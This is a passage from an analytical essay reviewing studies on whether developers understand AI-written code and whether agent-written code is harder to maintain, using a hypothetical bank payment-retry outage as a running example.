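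The model's crudest assumption is that all lines matter equally. Krüger and Hebig, in *What developers (care to) recall*, found that developers consider a system's architecture and the intent of its code the most important things to remember, and that what they consider important is related to what they recall correctly. A team could forget most of the lines and still know how the parts fit together. The model also ignores deleted code, departing staff and any help from an agent's explanations. It measures Osmani's gap between existing code and understood code, but a team that understands 24% of its code may have little comprehension debt if it rarely works on the rest.

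### Who borrows and who pays

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar objects that the word "debt" makes the practice sound worse than it is. People take out mortgages, companies borrow to expand, and a start-up may be right to accept messy code if it needs customers quickly. By the same reasoning, a team can sensibly skip learning how a prototype works if it will throw the prototype away in a month.

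This works if the borrower knows roughly how much it owes. Osmani thinks that teams usually take on technical debt knowingly but build up comprehension debt without deciding to, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine. Some of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees did decide to take it on. Yet even the interviewee who knew about the landmine could not say when it would go off or what it would destroy, which makes it hard to weigh the damage against the two days saved.

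The person who saves time by accepting AI-written code is often not the one who has to deal with the problems it causes. One interviewee complained that people downstream of whoever generated the code now have to check it. At the bank, the developer might save an afternoon by accepting an agent's retry, but seven months later the engineer on call would have to deal with the consequences, as would customers whose payments hung. Comprehension debt resembles pollution more than borrowing in this respect, because it affects people who never agreed to it.

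### Code that nobody touches again

Martin Fowler notes in *Technical Debt* that a team incurs interest on bad code only when it has to work on that code, whereas interest on a bank loan builds up with time. Bad code that never needs changing can be left alone. The same seems to hold for comprehension debt. If nobody will ever have to work on a piece of code, nobody needs to understand it, so there is no debt.

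Nobody can be sure which code this is. No one had edited the bank's retry for seven months when a new version of a library made it dangerous. In infrastructure software, a security hole or a change in someone else's program can suddenly turn settled code into urgent work, so the debt on such code is best thought of as a liability that may or may not fall due. Comprehension debt also grows while the code sits untouched, because people forget how the code works and leave, and in this respect it is closer to a bank loan than technical debt is.

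### Repayment on demand

James Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, argues that developers should make any part of a system easy to understand again when they need to, instead of trying to keep the whole system in their heads. He relies on tests, type declarations that state what data each piece of code accepts and returns, records of how the running system behaves, and an agent that explains the code. He says the debt carries almost no interest if these let a developer understand a forgotten part in minutes.

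This is a good answer for much ordinary maintenance, where a developer can spend an hour reading before making a change. Phoenix himself names two limits. The tests and records must already exist, or nobody can check the agent's explanation. People must also judge the main design decisions themselves, because a model may explain where the boundary between two components lies without detecting that it is in the wrong place.

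Storey (2026) writes in *cognitive debt revisited* that reading the code is only part of clearing cognitive debt, because the knowledge that has to be rebuilt was spread over people, documents, tests and conversations. Reading also cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Storey considers intent much harder to restore later than code quality, and sometimes impossible to restore.

Comprehension debt also differs from other debts in its timing. Most borrowers know when their payments are due, but an outage can come without warning, and engineers then need all the understanding they lack at once. Phoenix, who has about 350,000 lines of code in production, admits that he avoids the parts he merely approved at two in the morning. An engineer on call for infrastructure can't avoid such parts when they fail.

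A team could also escape the debt without learning anything, if its work came to require less understanding. Haldar points out that nobody inspects the machine instructions a compiler produces, because programmers trust compilers enough to work a level above them. He thinks agents have already reached this point for some kinds of application, but that in most cases people still have to supervise what agents write.

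## Do people understand the code that AI writes for them?

Premise 2 is that people understand AI-written code less well than code they write themselves, and that reading the finished code does not make up the difference. Researchers can test this by having people produce code with and without an AI and then testing them on it. Until recently hardly anyone had done so, probably because it seemed obvious that people know what they have just written. Oertel and colleagues looked through 95 earlier experiments on program comprehension and found none that tested people on their own code. Since late 2025, at least six research groups have published experiments on what people know after working with an AI.

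### Hunting for planted faults

Oertel and colleagues published the most direct test in November 2026. They analysed results from 35 students, academic staff and professional developers, who all knew at least basic Java programming. Each participant dealt with three small tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order.

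Each person solved one task alone, solved another with a chat-based language model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers rotated the tasks so that every task appeared in all three conditions. This crossover design compares people with themselves. If the AI users had been a separate group, one group might by chance have contained better programmers.

The participants didn't know they would be examined on the code. The researchers told them the study was about code quality and efficiency, because people who expect an exam might study their code unusually hard. Solutions had to pass the researchers' tests, so participants ended up with working code whether or not they had used the AI.

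The experimenter then added four faults by hand to each of the two programs the participant had produced, and five to a ready-made solution to the third task, which the participant had never seen. A fault might replace a plus with a minus, reverse a condition or make a number too large by one. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, with no other resources.

Finding faults is a reasonable proxy for comprehension because a fault is a mismatch between what code does and what it should do, and a person needs some idea of both to notice one. Someone who wrote the program can also compare it with what she remembers deciding, while a stranger has only the code and the task description to work from. The same test can be used whoever wrote the code, and it is easy to score.

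| | Self-written | AI-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

In a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participant's experience, people needed an estimated 28% longer per fault in AI-assisted code than in their own. This estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time people saved on self-written code runs from about 1% to 38%, so the loss of understanding could be substantial or almost nothing. The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code is much more certain, since people took more than twice as long per fault in code they had never seen.

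Two of the three ready-made solutions had also come from a language model, so most of the comparison with unseen code was between people who had asked for AI-written code, judged it and made it work, and people seeing such code for the first time. Prompting and checking evidently taught the first group a good deal. On this measure, they were much closer to people who had written the code themselves than to people who had never seen it.

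The test partly measured memory. Participants said they found 59.3% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in AI-assisted code. The result is still relevant to repair, because teams often need to rely on memory. The bank's reviewer helped end the outage because he remembered asking about forty thousand payments.

### Ten minutes saved, half a minute lost

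Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a solution alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the AI. The AI saved them about ten minutes, roughly twenty times the extra 30 seconds they later spent looking for faults. However, these times don't capture the full effect of comprehension debt.

However, the sum leaves out the faults that participants missed. They spent longer on the AI-assisted code but overlooked 20% of its faults, compared with 11.5% in their own code. In a program that sends payments, the harm from an overlooked fault depends little on how long somebody spent reading the code.

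The calculation may not hold for large systems either. Each solution in the experiment was a single method, a short piece of code that does one job, and a person who has forgotten it can reread it in a minute or two. An engineer facing an outage must first find out which of several hundred files matter and then how they interact. Rereading the bank's retry code would not show her that a library had begun to retry as well. The time saving also comes only once, when somebody writes the code, whereas everyone who later works on that code may lose time. Three participants told Oertel and colleagues that they noticed little or no difference on tasks this small but expected a bigger difference on larger tasks.

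Nobody has measured how steeply the loss of understanding grows as AI writes more of the code. The time saved on writing would grow too, and might still outweigh that loss for code that people seldom revisit.

### Measures other than fault-finding

Students who used a coding agent did worse on some measures than students who used a chatbot. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The study therefore compares an agent with a restricted chatbot and does not directly test either against working without AI.

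Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions about their own program with the full code hidden. In one type of question, they saw two snippets that did the same thing and had to pick the one from their program. Chatbot users were right 96% of the time and agent users 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions about what a snippet was for, chatbot users scored 86% and agent users 63%.

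The gap disappeared when the students had to predict how changing a given snippet would affect the game. Chatbot users scored 75% and agent users 74%. This is a problem for premise 2, because safe repair depends on predicting what a change will do, and the agent users apparently did that as well as the chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how a program behaves even if they don't know its code. The questions do look easy. One was about where an element on the page would go if the instruction that centred it were removed, which a student could answer from general knowledge of web pages. Still, the study gives no evidence that agent users are worse at predicting the effects of changes.

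It also included a practical test in which everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The analysis suggests that agent users started from better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. Better code can apparently make up for weaker understanding of it, at least in a program this small.

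In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues also tested people on code they had just produced. In their crossover experiment, 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers, did one task with any AI tools they liked and another with none. A language model then wrote technical questions about each person's code, and participants answered them in writing. The median score was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it. People completed more than twice as much of the task with AI, so they may have scored lower partly because they had to answer questions about more code. Balepur and colleagues checked for a similar effect in their own data and found that students' comprehension depended little on how much of the game they had finished.

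*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested developers' knowledge of a library, which is different from knowledge of their own program. The study asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic sells coding tools, so its commercial interest would favour the opposite result.

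The quiz is weak evidence of how well these developers knew the code they had produced. It is still relevant to infrastructure because the bank's outage began with a library whose new behaviour nobody at the bank had noticed.

Experiments on existing codebases come closer to infrastructure work, and their average results are weaker. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added one feature to a 3,818-line web application without AI and then another with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2 and finished the first part of the task in about half the time. They scored 52% on questions about the application without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 15 students, though, a real loss of several points could go undetected. The students also used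 Copilot second, when their familiarity with the application should have raised their scores, but the scores did not rise.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 students a larger system, an online shop of about 250 files. The students first added user registration, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then added a login function without AI or web search. After each task they sketched the system's structure and answered questions about it. Oertel and colleagues report no major difference in comprehension between the AI group and the rest. But Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages obscured differences between students. Some understood the system, planned their changes and carried them out themselves. Others made their own plan but relied on AI to execute it, and they kept a conceptual understanding. A further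 group let the AI direct the work, finished quickly, and then struggled when it was no longer available.

### Delegating the work or asking about it

The experiments gave more consistent results about the effect of how people used the AI than about the effect of having it at all. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted participants by how they used the AI.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
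|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are very small, and the 86% comes from two people. But those who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took no longer. Those who had the AI write or debug their code scored below 40%.

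Oertel and colleagues found something similar in an unplanned analysis. For each AI-assisted solution, they calculated what share of its lines the model had written and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. Participants took longer per fault when either share was high, and especially when both were, probably because they had barely engaged with the task or the code.

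In the Copilot study, reading the assistant's responses did not appear to replace reading the code. The students who understood the application better went from writing code back to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. The students who understood less spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, about three times the share of the others.

Asking the AI questions does not always help people understand the code. Six students in the game experiment asked the agent to explain the project. They averaged 63.5% on the comprehension questions, no better than the 65.4% averaged by students who copied the requirements into their prompts. Students who asked for specific changes in technical terms did best, averaging 74.3%. Perhaps those who needed an explanation of the whole project were already having trouble understanding it.

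Nobody in these studies was randomly assigned a style of use, which weakens all the comparisons. A good programmer may ask precise questions because she already understands the code. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for scores on a quiz about web programming and still saw the pattern, but a quiz of twelve multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that makes someone a good programmer. The problem is greater for Alakmeh and colleagues, who formed their groups partly from performance and comprehension data, so it is unsurprising that the groups differ in comprehension.

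Some findings suggest that people who delegate coding to AI miss what they would have learned from fixing their own errors. In the library experiment, participants who retyped the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so typing alone taught them nothing measurable. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the errors that AI users avoided came from misunderstanding how the library works, and people had to understand that to fix them. Similarly, five of the people who looked for planted faults said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look.

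This supports the explanation in premise 2, that writing code teaches people because it forces them to find things out. It also weakens the claim that reading cannot replace writing. If people learn by finding things out, they can do some of that with code an AI wrote, by asking why the retry reuses the old number and checking what happens if it doesn't. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues on people who relied on an external aid instead of their memory. These people remembered less when a memory test came as a surprise, but almost all of the loss vanished when they expected the test. Developers who expect to be on call for a piece of code might likewise learn it even though they didn't write it.

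### How closely people read AI-written code

In the game experiment, students using the agent could accept its changes file by file, accept them all with one click, edit or reject them, or send the next request, which automatically accepted the previous changes. They accepted everything with one click about half the time and went file by file about 14% of the time. The seven students who at some point went file by file averaged 77.7% on the comprehension questions, against 61.5% for the six who at some point let changes through automatically. But the file-by-file group also knew more about web programming to begin with, and still scored below the average for chatbot users. Some students saw no reason to review the changes because they could see the game working.

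Ten of the 33 people whose interviews Oertel and colleagues analysed had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". The researchers saw no clear difference between how people checked their AI-assisted solutions and how they checked their own. For example, 27 participants ran the supplied tests on their AI-assisted solution and 25 on their own, so they did not obviously use the time they had saved to check more carefully.

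Some people notice that they understand AI-assisted code less well. Before searching for faults, 12 of the 33 participants rated their understanding of their own solution higher, three rated the AI-assisted one higher, and 18 rated both the same. The ratings were of some use, since people found faults faster in code they said they understood better. The students who built the game also tended to know how well they understood their code, and agent users preferred the agent anyway. A team may therefore be able to learn something about its comprehension debt by asking its members, though more than half of the 33 reported no difference where the average score showed one.

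Evidence from ordinary work is mostly self-reported. Of the 116 Bangladeshi developers whom Latif and colleagues surveyed, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read the code more carefully reported accepting fewer such bugs. How well developers understood the code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's shared conventions, not on seniority. A team with strong conventions might therefore find an agent's code easier to read if the agent follows them.

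The evidence is even thinner for pull requests. Reviewers in Chen and Stratton's records still objected to changes, while one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees saw people giving up on reading the code, but neither finding shows how much a reviewer understands after approving a change. Someone who reviews an agent's pull request without having prompted it is most like the participants who searched unseen code, who needed 87.2 seconds per fault. If developers give agents increasingly large tasks in a single sentence, the nominal author of a change will also become more like someone reading unseen code.

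Giving developers a better view of the code may improve their understanding only a little. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a coding agent with a live map of the project and eight others the agent alone. The two groups had similar main comprehension scores, although those with the map showed more knowledge of how the parts were related.

### How far the results reach

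Many of the participants were students. Professional developers may also be affected, since in the library experiment the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. But none of these studies tested engineers on a system they maintain. Maintainers have more reason to remember their code than a student adding a feature to a stranger's web application, because they may have to repair it later.

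The tests also came minutes after the coding. People forget even code they wrote themselves, especially if they have touched it only once. They found most of the faults in their own code by remembering it, so they might have lost much of their advantage by the seventh month, when the bank's retry caused trouble. They may remember the reason for a design longer than the code itself. A developer who worked out for herself why a payment needs its original number might remember that for years, but the experiments did not test this.

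The models were weaker than those of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a small model that ran on their own machines. When they tested it on the grading task beforehand, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants who were assigned that task with the AI probably had to work out what was wrong, and so learned something about the code. A current agent would probably have given them a correct solution at once. On the other hand, better models may write code that is closer to what developers expect, and explain it better. Where people just want to finish, better models seem more likely to reduce understanding than to improve it, because those people have no reason to ask for the explanation.

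Finally, the experiments tested individuals, whereas safe repair depends on teams. Most members of a team did not write the code they are reading, and it may matter little to them whether a colleague or an agent wrote it. But who wrote it affects whether they can ask someone who knows it. If, purely for illustration, the fault-finding results carried over to the bank, the engineer on call could ask a colleague who would find 80% of the faults instead of one who would find 88.5%. If an agent had made the change unattended and nobody had studied it, she could only call people who would find 66.9%, the same share she might find herself.

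Premise 2 is therefore probably true of people who hand a task to an AI and accept a result that works. The loss of understanding looks modest for short programs written with a chatbot, and agents probably make it larger because they leave people less to work out. The premise's claim that reading cannot replace writing is too strong. The experiments show only that the reading people usually do doesn't replace it, and people who keep questioning and checking the code may lose little. The evidence is weakest on predicting what a change will do, the ability that matters most for repair. Neither the game experiment nor the Copilot study found a clear loss of that ability, and nobody has yet tested it on a large system months after an agent wrote the code.

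## Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

In the web game experiment, better code seemed to make up for the agent users' weaker understanding of it. According to Premise 3, AI-written code does not generally have this advantage. The weaker form of the premise, that such code is no easier to maintain than human-written code, is enough for the argument. The stronger form is that it is harder to maintain.

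### How researchers measure maintainability

Maintainability is how easily someone other than the writer can correct, extend and adapt code. Researchers can measure it directly by giving the code to another developer, asking for a change and timing the work. That is expensive, so most studies rely on indirect measures that a program can calculate.

Two of these measure complexity. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which for simple code is the number of loops and conditions plus one. Cognitive complexity is meant to reflect how hard the code is to read, so it also penalises nesting. Each loop or condition scores one point, plus one for every loop or condition it sits inside, and an "else" scores one. The bank's retry, without its pauses, might look like this:

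```python
def send_order(order):
    for attempt in range(4):
        reply = network.send(order)
        if reply is not None:
            if reply.accepted:
                return "paid"
            else:
                return "refused"
    return "no reply"
```

One loop and two conditions give a cyclomatic complexity of 4. For cognitive complexity, the loop scores 1, the first condition 2, the condition inside it 3 and the "else" 1, which makes 7. A tidier version does exactly the same thing:

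```python
def send_order(order):
    for attempt in range(4):
        reply = network.send(order)
        if reply is None:
            continue
        if reply.accepted:
            return "paid"
        return "refused"
    return "no reply"
```

The cyclomatic complexity is still 4, but the cognitive complexity falls to 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 because neither condition is inside the other. Most programmers would probably find this version slightly easier to read.

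Neither score reflects the fault that would matter most to the bank. If a line added to the loop gives the order a new identification number before each attempt, both scores stay the same, but customers may pay twice. The scores also don't depend on whether anyone wrote down why the number must not change. When a study reports the cognitive complexity of a whole codebase, it adds up the scores of all the functions, so the total can rise simply because the project grows.

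Other indirect measures of maintainability also have gaps. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used SonarQube, a program that checks code for known problems. SonarQube usually counts a passage as duplicated if at least ten consecutive statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols) appear elsewhere, so it misses passages that do the same job with different code. It also uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to warn about suspicious patterns. Some of these warnings are false alarms, and a simple count gives a trivial warning the same weight as a dangerous one. Rework, the amount of code that people have to change again, is a closer measure of actual effort. But people also change good code to add features, and they may leave bad code alone because they are afraid to change it.

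### Giving the code to another developer

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured maintainability directly. They recruited 151 volunteers, 95% of them professional developers, to work on a recipe-search website of about 2,500 lines of Java. In the first phase, developers produced 76 solutions that added a time filter to the search, 39 with AI assistants (mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor) and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants each added a cost filter to a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without using AI.

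The second phase was randomised, so any difference between its two groups should come from the code they received and not from their own ability. In the first phase, which was not randomised, the AI users were people who preferred working with AI, and they included more Java beginners.

| Measured in the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending code written without AI (35 people) |
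|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min |
| CodeHealth score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines that tests cover | 70% | 70% |
| Self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. CodeHealth is a score that falls with every "code smell", a pattern that tends to make code hard to follow. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the score. A second analysis found that people who inherited code from habitual AI users had slightly healthier code at the end, by about 0.1 points. But 55% of those who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the others.

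The experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a moderate burden or a considerable advantage, and it cannot confirm even the weaker form of premise 3.

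The completion times also include work that had little to do with the inherited code. Many participants struggled to install the tools or had not used Java for years, and one reported that the code changes themselves probably took less than five minutes. About half of participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on participants' estimates of their working time. Random assignment stops these problems from favouring one group, but they make a real difference harder to detect.

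### What happens to projects that adopt AI

Repository studies look at far more code over a longer time, but nobody assigns projects to use AI at random. Projects that adopt it may already have been growing faster than others. Researchers try to remove this bias with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted a tool with the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose the average numbers of warnings per project were these:

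| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 200 | 290 | +90 |
| Similar projects that did not | 180 | 200 | +20 |
| Difference | | | +70 |

The adopters started with more warnings, and warnings were rising in both groups. If the adopters had followed the same trend as the rest, they would have reached 220. They reached 290, so the tool's estimated effect is 70 additional warnings, an increase of about 32%. This estimate assumes that the adopters would have followed that trend without the tool. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption.

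He et al. used this method to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects. Most of the adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025. Agarwal et al. later used the same method to study coding agents, and separated projects that already used an AI code editor from those with no trace of one.

| Estimated effect of adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
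|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%* | +36.3% | +3.1%* |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0%* | +7.9%* | −0.9%* |

*\* not statistically significant*

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. (He and colleagues' paper gives the rise in complexity as 25% in its discussion but 41.6% in its table of results.) Both effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings also made most of the commits, which suggests that Cursor caused them.

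The growth of the code explains much of this rise. He and colleagues also used a second model that followed speed, size and quality from month to month. Compared with other projects growing at the same pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. The same model linked higher complexity to slower development afterwards, which is some evidence that the metric reflects a real problem. But complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed, so the researchers suspect that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

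The evidence on agents shows a similar pattern but is weaker. Agarwal and colleagues report rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity. However, in projects that already used AI editors, complexity was significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first pull request from an agent. The agent can't have caused that early difference, and whatever did may also have caused part of the later one. This group was also small, with 117 projects and 73 for comparison.

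*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) measured effort instead of complexity. It examined Microsoft-owned open-source projects after GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The preview officially supported only some programming languages, so projects in other languages served as the comparison. In the supported languages, pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before they met the project's standards. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits, while the core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits.

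The rise in rework is small, and it comes from changes made before the code was merged, so it doesn't show that the merged code was harder to maintain. The shift in experienced developers' work matters more for infrastructure. They had more code to check and less time to write their own, mainly because other people were sending them more. The tool, a forerunner of today's agents, mostly completed lines of code, but agents make it even easier to submit code.

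### Following the code after it merges

Since early 2026, several groups have tracked individual lines or files of agent-written code to see how soon people change them. If agents' code were disposable or faulty, people should have to change it sooner than human-written code.

AI-written code mostly isn't changed more often than human-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 agent-created files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects for at least six months. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes. The gap narrowed after three months. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects and found that at any given moment, a line from an agent's pull request was about 17% less likely to be changed than a line from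 a human's.

That 17% comes from giving every pull request equal weight. When Rahman and colleagues gave every line equal weight instead, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant. They illustrate the effect of weighting with a hypothetical project that merges 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the others add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests.

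The studies disagree more sharply about why people change the code, which bears more directly on maintainability. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects for 13 months. People changed agents' code and human code at similar overall rates, but they made corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and the undoing of earlier changes) to agents' code at a 46% higher rate. Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that corrections made up similar shares of the changes to agents' code (35.6%) and human code (32.5%). In Sawada and colleagues' sample, bug fixes made up a smaller share of changes to agents' files (11.7%) than to human files (16.8%).

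Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalysed their own data in 88 ways to find out why such studies conflict. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous engineer, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 versions showed that people changed Devin's code sooner. Only three did when the analysis accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. If one person reformats 10,000 lines in an afternoon, counting that as 10,000 independent events makes the result look far more certain than it is.

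Sorting changes by purpose was also difficult. Many studies use keywords in commit messages, but a search for "auth", meant to find authentication changes, also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that marks many agents' commits. Language models' labels matched human judges' labels about as closely as two humans' labels matched each other, while keyword rules matched much less closely. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and one of them confirmed that the method matched hand labels on a sample of 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues repeated that study's design on their own data, the result for corrective maintenance depended on which classifier they used. The 46% figure is the best available sign that agents' code needs more repair, but it may therefore be unreliable.

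People still make most of the changes to code written by AI agents. In Sawada and colleagues' study, humans made 83% of the changes to agents' files, compared with 93% for human-written files. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had reported that most follow-up fixes came from the agent that wrote the code, but Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most modifications by every measure they used. So at least until early 2026, it mattered whether humans could work with agents' code.

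Infrequent changes are also hard to interpret. Sawada and colleagues note that developers might leave agents' files alone because they find them hard to understand, or because the files do little in the running system. The bank's retry would have counted as a success in a study of this kind until the Monday it helped cause an outage.

Nobody has yet shown directly whether technical debt builds up faster in agents' code than in people's. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this but has no results yet. In the planned study, agents will redo issues that people resolved before 2021, starting from the same code, to compare how complexity, duplication and other measures grow from one release to the next. The nearest evidence comes from Xia and Miller, who found that when agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month,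 the rate of corrective maintenance was higher in the next. Across projects, the burden was also about 6% greater for every additional ten percentage points of changes merged without review. Either pattern could have another cause, such as a deadline that leads a team both to use agents more and to skip reviews.

### When agents build on agents' code

As agents take over more maintenance, it also matters how well they can work on code that other agents wrote. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this with 1,377 tasks from public benchmarks, each based on a real change to an open-source project. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the change would affect, asked an agent to write them again, and kept only versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. Then they gave an agent the benchmark task twice, once starting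 from the agent's version and once from the original human code.

In most comparisons, the agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent code than on human code. On the benchmark with the longest changes, the success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 13.1 points for GLM 4.7, but rose by 0.8 points for GPT-5. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful one was built on human code 64.3% of the time. The loss was largest for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and smallest for bug fixes.

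The usual complexity metrics mostly did not explain which attempts went wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. Both versions had passed the same tests, so these differences caused problems only when someone asked for new behaviour. This resembles Naur's point that many changes produce the correct behaviour but only some fit the design.

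The comparison may be somewhat unfair to agent code. The follow-up tasks and their tests came from the projects' own history, so they were made for the human version. The models may also have seen that version during training, since the projects are all public. Either would make the human code easier for an agent to build on without making it better.

The experiment covers a single step, but a real codebase goes through hundreds. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests longer sequences by having an agent repeatedly extend its own code as the requirements change. The agent sees only a description of what the program should do, not the tests, so it has to choose the structure itself. For example, a code search program designed around text patterns works well until the requirements call for searching by the code's structure, and then the agent has to rewrite nearly everything. An agent can pass every test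 along the way and still make the next step harder, which benchmarks that test a single change can't detect.

Well-kept code may help agents too, though the evidence is limited. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave an agent 33 tasks on six pairs of codebases that differed in how clean they were. Cleaner code did not affect whether the agent finished the tasks, but it did reduce the agent's footprint. If agents leave more behind when they work in cluttered code, the clutter could build up over time, but the experiment was too short to show that.

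### Why the experiment and the repository studies differ

Borg's experiment found no reliable difference, while the repository studies found that complexity rose by 35% to 43%. Both results can be right, mainly because the studies measured different things.

The experiment compared code for the same feature, while the repository studies compared whole projects, which can also differ in how much code they have. Suppose AI use leaves a project with 30% more code than it would otherwise have had, and each line is on average 9% more complex. The project's total complexity would then be about 1.42 times as high (1.30 × 1.09). A developer extending one feature would encounter only the 9% increase in complexity per line. If that made the work 9% slower, a 173-minute job would take about 16 minutes longer, a difference far too small for the experiment to detect.

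Whether the extra code is a burden depends on what it does. If it provides features that people want, the project is more useful as well as more work to maintain. Some of the extra code in the experiment was of little use to anyone. Four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines for a feature that nobody without AI needed more than 660 lines to build. One of them added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large styling library, and this solution received the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. Someone taking over that project would have clean code, but much more of it to read. In the earlier model of learning and forgetting, the team fell behind because the codebase grew, and code quality played no part.

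The projects also differ from infrastructure in ways that could exaggerate the harm. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer, and many probably had nobody whose job was to review changes. A bank or a cloud provider usually requires reviews and extensive tests, which should catch some bad code. Xia and Miller's finding about unreviewed changes is consistent with this. But reviewers may read less carefully as the volume of code grows, which would weaken this protection.

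It is also unclear how well complexity scores predict how much effort it takes a person to change the code. A 39% rise in cognitive complexity does not mean that changes take 39% longer. The metrics were designed for human-written code, and they did not explain most of the agents' difficulties in Patel and colleagues' experiment. If AI-written code is hard to maintain because its error handling is odd or the reasons behind it are missing, the metrics may understate the problem.

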